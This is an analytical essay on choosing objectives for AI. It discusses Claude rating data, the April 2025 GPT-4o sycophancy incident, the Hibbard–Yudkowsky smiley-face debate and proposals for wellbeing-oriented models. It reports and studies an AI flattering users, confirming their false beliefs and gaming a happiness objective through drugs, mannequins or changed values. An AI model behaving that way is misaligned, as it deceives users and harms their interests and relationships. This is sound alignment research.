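Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when the conversation carried a moderate or severe risk. They gave a thumbs-up less often than average when there were signs that they had acted against their own values or adopted value judgements that weren't theirs.

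The ratings don't establish that people enjoy giving up control and regret it later. The researchers didn't ask anyone to rate the same conversation twice. They also used expressions of regret to identify many of the cases where harm had occurred, so low ratings in those cases are to be expected.

Users who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave more thumbs-up than average, so a company that judged Claude by these ratings would count their conversations as successes. Some of these users had come to believe that the police or intelligence services were watching them, and had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions as a result. They resemble Carroll and colleagues' hypothetical Bob, who rates conspiracy theories highly once he believes them.

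In Bob's case, the system converts him so that he will give it better ratings later, whereas Claude's users mostly arrived with their own suspicions, which Claude confirmed. Nothing in the data suggests that Claude was trying to change their minds to get better ratings. An AI trained on such ratings could still learn to confirm people's suspicions without planning to convert them.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

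OpenAI had already trained a model on such ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores a model's replies with several reward signals and trains the model to produce higher-scoring replies. For an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

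An example with invented scores shows how this could happen. Suppose Mara asks about her silence towards her friend, and the model could reply in two ways.

| | Main signal | Users' ratings | Total with 30% weight on ratings | Total with 50% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You may have hurt her" | 7 | 5 | 6.4 | 6 |
| "You did nothing wrong" | 4 | 9 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

Each reply's scores on the two signals stay the same, but the flattering reply gets the higher total once users' ratings count for half of it. A developer who checked each signal separately would find nothing wrong with either.

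OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback.

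Before the release, some expert testers had told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage, and it gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns.

OpenAI describes this explanation as an early assessment, and the other changes in the update may have mattered as much as the ratings. Training on human preferences doesn't always make a model worse. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to get a model to take over people's decisions, then used a standard preference model, which predicts which replies people would prefer, to choose among up to 32 replies to each. Choosing this way did little to increase or reduce how often the selected reply took over the decision. The preference model had learned to favour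 honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones, which may be why it did better than raw ratings would have.

### Approval and wellbeing

Developers trained most of these systems largely on what people approved of, and some companion services also have reason to keep people talking. None of the studies tested an AI trained to improve people's wellbeing over months or years. Their results are therefore evidence against using approval as a proxy for wellbeing, but only indirect evidence against wellbeing as a goal.

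A hedonist can accept nearly all of these findings. The warm chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial felt good at first but left people no happier after a month, so a hedonist would have no reason to recommend them. An AI that aimed to make Mara happy, rather than just to please her, might have told her to ring her friend. Proposals to train AI for wellbeing start from this difference between pleasing people and making them happier. But the trials also measured loneliness and depression with questionnaires, and a system trained to improve those scores could learn to do so without improving wellbeing.

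To test whether happiness itself can displace what people value, researchers would need to study an AI that made people lastingly happier and check what else had changed. Cheng and colleagues' experiments come closest, because the flattered participants felt surer of themselves and less inclined to apologise. But the researchers didn't measure participants' happiness a year later. Hedonists and their critics would agree that the chatbot had served Mara badly if she lost her friend and was miserable, and would disagree only if she never apologised, lost her friend and was happier for it.

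## Ways of writing an AI's objective

Developers who don't want an AI to seek its users' approval need to give it another objective. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, suggested human happiness in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He didn't trust fixed laws for machines, because laws are always ambiguous and he pictured "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted machines to love people instead. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language, then build this ability into more powerful machines, which would learn to do whatever made people happy.

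### The smiling faces

Yudkowsky criticized the idea in an exchange with Hibbard (2003) on a public mailing list, describing two ways the machine could meet its goal and still cause a disaster. It could give everyone a happiness drug or build "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". In a later book chapter, he replaced the mannequins with molecular pictures of smiley faces covering the galaxy.

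In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this self-contradictory, because a machine intelligent enough to take over the galaxy would surely be able to tell a smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky (2006) replied by email that the mistake looks stupid only to people who know what the programmers wanted. He argued that the machine doesn't inspect its code and reject any mistakes, because the machine is the code. While the machine is too weak to make molecular faces, nobody teaches it not to count them as smiles. Once it can make them, trillions of tiny smiles outweigh the frowns of a few programmers.

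Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* explains why examples alone can't settle what counts as a smile. There are 16 possible pictures made of four squares, each black or white, and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways of sorting them into smiles and non-smiles. After a teacher has labelled ten of the pictures, 64 ways of sorting still fit the labels, and each unlabelled picture counts as a smile in exactly half of them. A black-and-white photograph measuring 256 by 256 has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible photographs, and a teacher could label only a tiny fraction of them.

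The machine's response to a new picture therefore depends on how it generalises. Yudkowsky thinks Hibbard instantly rejects the molecular smile because he knows he doesn't want a machine to make such smiles. But someone sorting paintings would say that the *Mona Lisa* is smiling, even though she is only paint.

Learning systems don't treat every way of sorting as equally likely, and they have since generalised far better than this arithmetic might suggest. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that language models absorb human values, along with human knowledge, from the text they learn from. A current chatbot can easily explain why a molecular smiley face isn't a happy person. Hibbard seems to have been right that machines would learn the difference, but a machine can know the difference and still not act on it. For example, one version of GPT-4o flattered its users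 even though it could presumably have explained what flattery was.

### Measuring happiness badly, and valuing nothing else

The mannequins and the drug illustrate different faults. Mannequins feel nothing, so a machine that built them would have measured happiness badly, and better measurement would prevent this. Better measurement would not rule out the drug, because if the drug worked, the people who took it really would be happy. In that case, the machine would have gone wrong only if something besides happiness matters.

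In 2001, Hibbard warned against having machines maximise a single number such as average happiness, since that might reward them for causing the deaths of unhappy people. In an email, Hibbard (2006) listed further precautions. The machine would average across people, give unhappiness extra weight, and count anyone who died as maximally unhappy.

Suppose three people score 8, 6 and 1 out of 10 for happiness, an average of 5. If the third dies, the average of the survivors rises to 7, but if the dead person counts as 0, the average falls to about 4.7. Counting the dead as 0 therefore removes the incentive to kill the third person, but it fails if the machine can also create people. The machine could kill all three and create seven people who each score 10, which would raise the average of all ten, including the dead, to 7. Giving unhappiness more weight wouldn't prevent this, because the machine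 could compensate by creating more people who score 10.

Robin Lee Powell, another member of the list, expected the machine to find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that most of us wouldn't call such people satisfied with their lives. He said we look for activity, love, meaningful work and curious conversation, and that the machine would learn to look for them too. Powell thought no such fix would be enough, because the machine would still aim only to make people happy, regardless of what they said they wanted.

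Hibbard's reply helps, mainly because he uses "happiness" to cover much of what people value. By his standard, Mara might not count as happy after selling the bookshop, however cheerful she felt. A hedonist would say that he was no longer talking about happiness. Hibbard also wanted the machine to keep relearning from people what happiness looks like, since their ways of expressing it may change. This gives the machine a reason to change those expressions itself, as in Bob's case, if it can teach people to use the word "satisfaction" for something easier to produce.

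Hibbard's own plan included removing emotions. He imagined that people could move their minds into machines and gain greater intelligence and an indefinite lifespan if they learned to love everyone. "Constant and irresistible negative reinforcement" would make them unlearn their selfish and negative feelings. He admitted that people wouldn't be themselves without those feelings, but he thought they would agree to the change, and he saw it as a chance to improve human nature.

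### Five objectives and one bookshop

Happiness is only one objective a designer could give an AI. The table shows how an AI would probably treat Mara under each of five objectives.

| Objective | Back pain | Grief | Bookshop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured happiness | Ends it, or makes her report less of it | Ends it | Removes her attachment and sells | Rewards changing what she cares about |
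| Present preferences | Ends it | Lets her sleep but leaves her missing her sister | Keeps it open | Follows mistaken wishes and can't help people who have no clear ones |
| Idealised preferences | Ends it | Depends on which ideal Mara it consults | Depends on which ideal Mara it consults | Can overrule her for reasons she has never heard |
| A minimum of relief, then choice | Ends it | Treats the worst of it and leaves the rest to her | Leaves it alone | Someone has to set the minimum |
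| Several goods, with limits | Ends it | Offers to ease it, if she can still think about her sister | Shows her the accounts and lets her decide | Doesn't protect anything missing from the list |

An AI with any of these objectives would get rid of Mara's back pain, though with the first it might do so by changing her answers. An AI that follows her present preferences would also treat her grief and her shop much as she would like, but it would go along with her preferences not to ring her friend and to hear that she did nothing wrong. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas thinks preference-based ethics for AI faces serious objections. He proposes a "humanistic" ethics that recognises many values, gives weight to procedures as well as outcomes, and treats taking part in decisions as central to human wellbeing. On that view, it would matter that Mara herself made the decision about the shop,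 even if an AI could have predicted it.

An AI that follows idealised preferences, as in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, could correct Mara's mistake about her friend. It could also decide that she would have sold the shop years ago if she had been better informed.

Under the fourth, less demanding objective, the AI brings everyone who doesn't refuse up to a minimum level of relief from suffering, and above that it does only what people ask. It tries to reduce the total amount by which people fall short of the minimum. If the minimum is 4 out of 10, moving someone from 1 to 4 reduces the total by 3, but moving someone from 6 to 9 doesn't change it. Creating blissful new minds doesn't change it either, so this AI would have no reason to make hedonium.

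An AI that minimizes how far people's scores fall below a target would have a reason to kill them, because a dead person would have no shortfall. Hibbard's rule removes this reason by scoring a dead person as 0. If the target is 4, killing someone who scores 1 raises her shortfall from 3 to 4. But the rule also gives the AI a reason to keep a dying woman alive when she wants to stop treatment, unless her refusal takes priority.

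If removing Mara's back pain raised her from 3 to 5, the AI would stop there and leave the grief and the shop to her. It would offer help to someone whose grief alone put him at 2, even if that grief were entirely fitting, because the minimum depends only on how badly people suffer. That seems acceptable if the AI brings him up to 4 and leaves him sad. But the designer still has to decide where severe suffering ends, and an AI inclined to intervene more could describe ordinary sadness as severe.

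The fifth objective resembles an idea of the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, which Heylighen recounts. Ashby held that reaching a goal means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits, rather than maximizing one number. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, whatever an objective omits ends up at its minimum. A limit raises that minimum, but only for things the designer thought to list. Heylighen considers a complete list impossible, partly because people aren't aware of many of their own values.

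Human agency, meaning people's ability to make their own decisions and act on them, works better as a limit on what an AI may do than as one more good to add up. Suppose removing Mara's attachment would lower her agency by 5 points and raise her happiness by 9. An AI that adds the two would remove it for a net gain of 4 points. If the AI instead had a rule against changing what she cares about without her agreement, it would not remove the attachment, however large the gain. But the rule would also protect an attachment that was ruining her life and that she refused to discuss.

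### A wellbeing mode for language models

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want language model providers to build something like the fifth objective. They ask for at least one widely available, opt-in mode that aims at long-term wellbeing instead of approval of the next reply. They distinguish wellbeing from constant pleasure, pointing out that a woman in labour can be in great pain and extremely happy, and that people can enjoy smoking while despising the habit.

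They organise the problem around three tensions. The first is between users' immediate feelings and their longer-term interests, since the reply that feels best now may not serve the user in a month. The second is between the user's interests and other people's. If a chatbot persuades Mara that she owes her friend nothing, Mara may be pleased, but her friend is worse off. The third is between doing what users say and guiding them. A chatbot that always complies is no use as a coach, but users will get annoyed and ignore one that lectures them.

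On guidance, the proposal would let users choose a role for the AI: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. A coach would have to explain briefly why it disagreed, citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could always overrule it.

Changing what the AI learns from is harder. In one example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but after several weeks the user may still not have faced the obvious explanation that the person isn't interested. To catch this, a company could score each reply for qualities that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping people tolerate uncertainty. It could also train a second model to predict how a conversation will turn out. The most expensive option would be to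 follow users for weeks and compare whole conversations by their results.

The second method can use potential-based shaping, which gives the AI credit at each turn for the change in the predicted outcome. If the prediction starts at 4, drops to 3 when the chatbot asks an awkward question, then rises to 6 and finally 7, the credits are −1, +3 and +1. They add up to 3, the difference between the last prediction and the first, so the AI can't collect extra credit by taking a roundabout route. Anderson and colleagues note that the technique doesn't help anyone decide which outcome to aim for.

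That choice could reintroduce value loss. One outcome they suggest is reduced regret. If an AI talked Mara out of her attachment and then helped her sell, she would have no regret, but by Harman's argument her gladness wouldn't show that selling was better. Progress towards her goals is a safer measure while the goals remain hers, but the AI could also speed up her progress by persuading her to adopt easier ones.

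Anderson and colleagues want an AI to have several objectives, with firm bounds on manipulation. Those bounds and her right to overrule the AI would each help Mara more than the wellbeing scores would. Anderson and colleagues concede that an optional mode doesn't eliminate paternalism, because defaults and labels still steer people, and they want someone to audit those too. The people who most need a coach may also not choose one. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants preferred the chatbot that flattered them.

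### What OpenAI asks of its models

Companies already publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganised the company's guidance around five values, none of which is happiness: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises what the values mean. Faithfulness is the foundation and involves understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected and doing work that people can rely on. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them,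 and users direct the model within the limits set by both.

OpenAI's earlier *our approach to the model spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". OpenAI's reason is that if models obeyed only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be judging moral questions for everybody. The goal still has a role when the rules are ambiguous. An older announcement, *sharing the latest model spec*, likewise says models should help users make their own best decisions and not steer them with an agenda.

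In Mara's case, this is closest to the second objective, with parts of the fifth. A model that followed the Spec would help her run the shop because she wants to run it. It would tell her the truth about the accounts and wouldn't try to make her stop caring. These are commitments about how a model should act, and a company can train a model towards them without being sure of the result.

The Spec leaves more to judgement where its values conflict. Suppose Mara asks a chatbot every night for a letter in her sister's voice. Faithfulness to her intent favours writing it. Care might favour asking how she is sleeping, and concern for her agency could support either. OpenAI says it wants models to understand human values so that they can use good judgement where instructions don't cover a case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version solid and much like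 the old one, but complains that many of its new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons. Such examples don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

### The cost of leaving people alone

An AI that mostly does what people ask can still fail them. Stephen Cave, who directs research on the future of intelligence at Cambridge, argues in *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026) that averting an apocalypse is not enough and that people also need visions of utopia. Drawing lessons from the turmoil of the twentieth century, he recommends a pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope. He wants AI to help establish the conditions in which people flourish, which leaves room for them to do the flourishing themselves. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) complains that even the optimistic visions common in San Francisco leave people little room to do so. One person building AI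 at a large company told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he could see no alternative.

Someone who cares about suffering might reply that self-determination is easier to value when you aren't in pain. Mara has had back pain for eleven years. If an AI had found a safe treatment in the first year and its developers had spent the next ten making sure she would still be the same person, their caution would have left her in pain for those ten years. She could never get those years back, although people who favour caution often say that we can always intervene later, while we may not be able to undo a change.

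Suppose a treatment would end severe pain for 99 people in every 100 and take away something the remaining person valued. That person would be easy to identify and might sue. If the developers withheld the treatment, the 99 would stay in pain, and few would know that anyone had made a decision about them. A fair comparison has to count both harms, but counting them doesn't settle how much loss to one person would outweigh relief for the rest.

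An AI that relieves suffering only when asked would also fail people who can't or don't ask. A baby with colic can't ask for relief, and someone with severe depression may not ask because she believes that nothing could help or that she doesn't deserve help. This is the best reason for a guaranteed minimum of relief, which an AI would offer without being asked.

The case for intervening is overwhelming for the back pain and strong for whatever keeps Mara awake at night. It hardly applies to her attachment to the bookshop, which isn't making her suffer. Nor can it justify acting in secret, except perhaps where nobody could ask the person first. Some emotions also harm other people. A man's hatred may frighten his whole family, and they have a claim to protection whether or not he wants to change. An AI could often protect them by helping them leave, without changing his emotions.

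### Consent, reversal and trial periods

Requiring consent ensures that Mara decides for herself and lets her neighbour decide differently. This works best if the AI asks about each change separately, so that she can accept relief from pain without also agreeing to lose her grief. But consent can't ensure that she understands what she is giving up, and it protects her less once most other people have agreed. If every other bookseller had given up grief and worked cheerfully through every bereavement, Mara could still refuse, but she might lose more income than she could afford.

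Reversibility limits the damage when she has chosen badly, but only if the AI can restore what it removed and somebody wants it back. A painkiller wears off on its own, but if the AI removed her attachment to the shop, she would never ask for it back, even if the AI knew exactly how to restore it. Some consequences would be permanent anyway, since a buyer who had gutted the shop couldn't return her grandfather's shelves.

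A trial period can solve part of this if the change ends automatically. The AI might remove Mara's attachment for three months, during which nobody could sell the shop, and then restore it. She would decide afterwards, with her old loyalty and a memory of living without it. Her decision would be much better evidence than one based on a description, and better than one made while the attachment was gone. But the AI would still have to restore a feeling she might beg it to leave out. She could agree in advance that it should ignore her, but someone would then have to explain to her, while she was contented, why her earlier instructions counted for more than her present ones.

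Trials are also unsafe for anything that creates a craving. A month on Parfit's drug would leave a person wanting more, and the craving would keep her from judging the drug fairly. Other effects take too long to appear in a trial. A trial of Mara's life without grief would have to include her sister's birthday, and she might not notice how her friendships had changed until one of her friends died.

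Trying a change on a small group first can reveal common harms but easily misses rare ones. If a treatment makes 1 person in 100 stop caring about their family, a trial with 50 people has about a 60 per cent chance of including nobody who is affected (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). With 300 people, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Even the larger trial would miss the harm if the researchers used only a questionnaire on mood, because they would record the affected person as a success.

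Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends keeping options open, partly by making new arrangements for global governance explicitly temporary. A government could likewise make an AI's authority to alter people's feelings expire after ten years unless voters renewed it. But by then the AI would have altered many of the voters, and those voters would probably approve. The vote would be a better test if enough people had remained unaltered and the government counted their votes separately.
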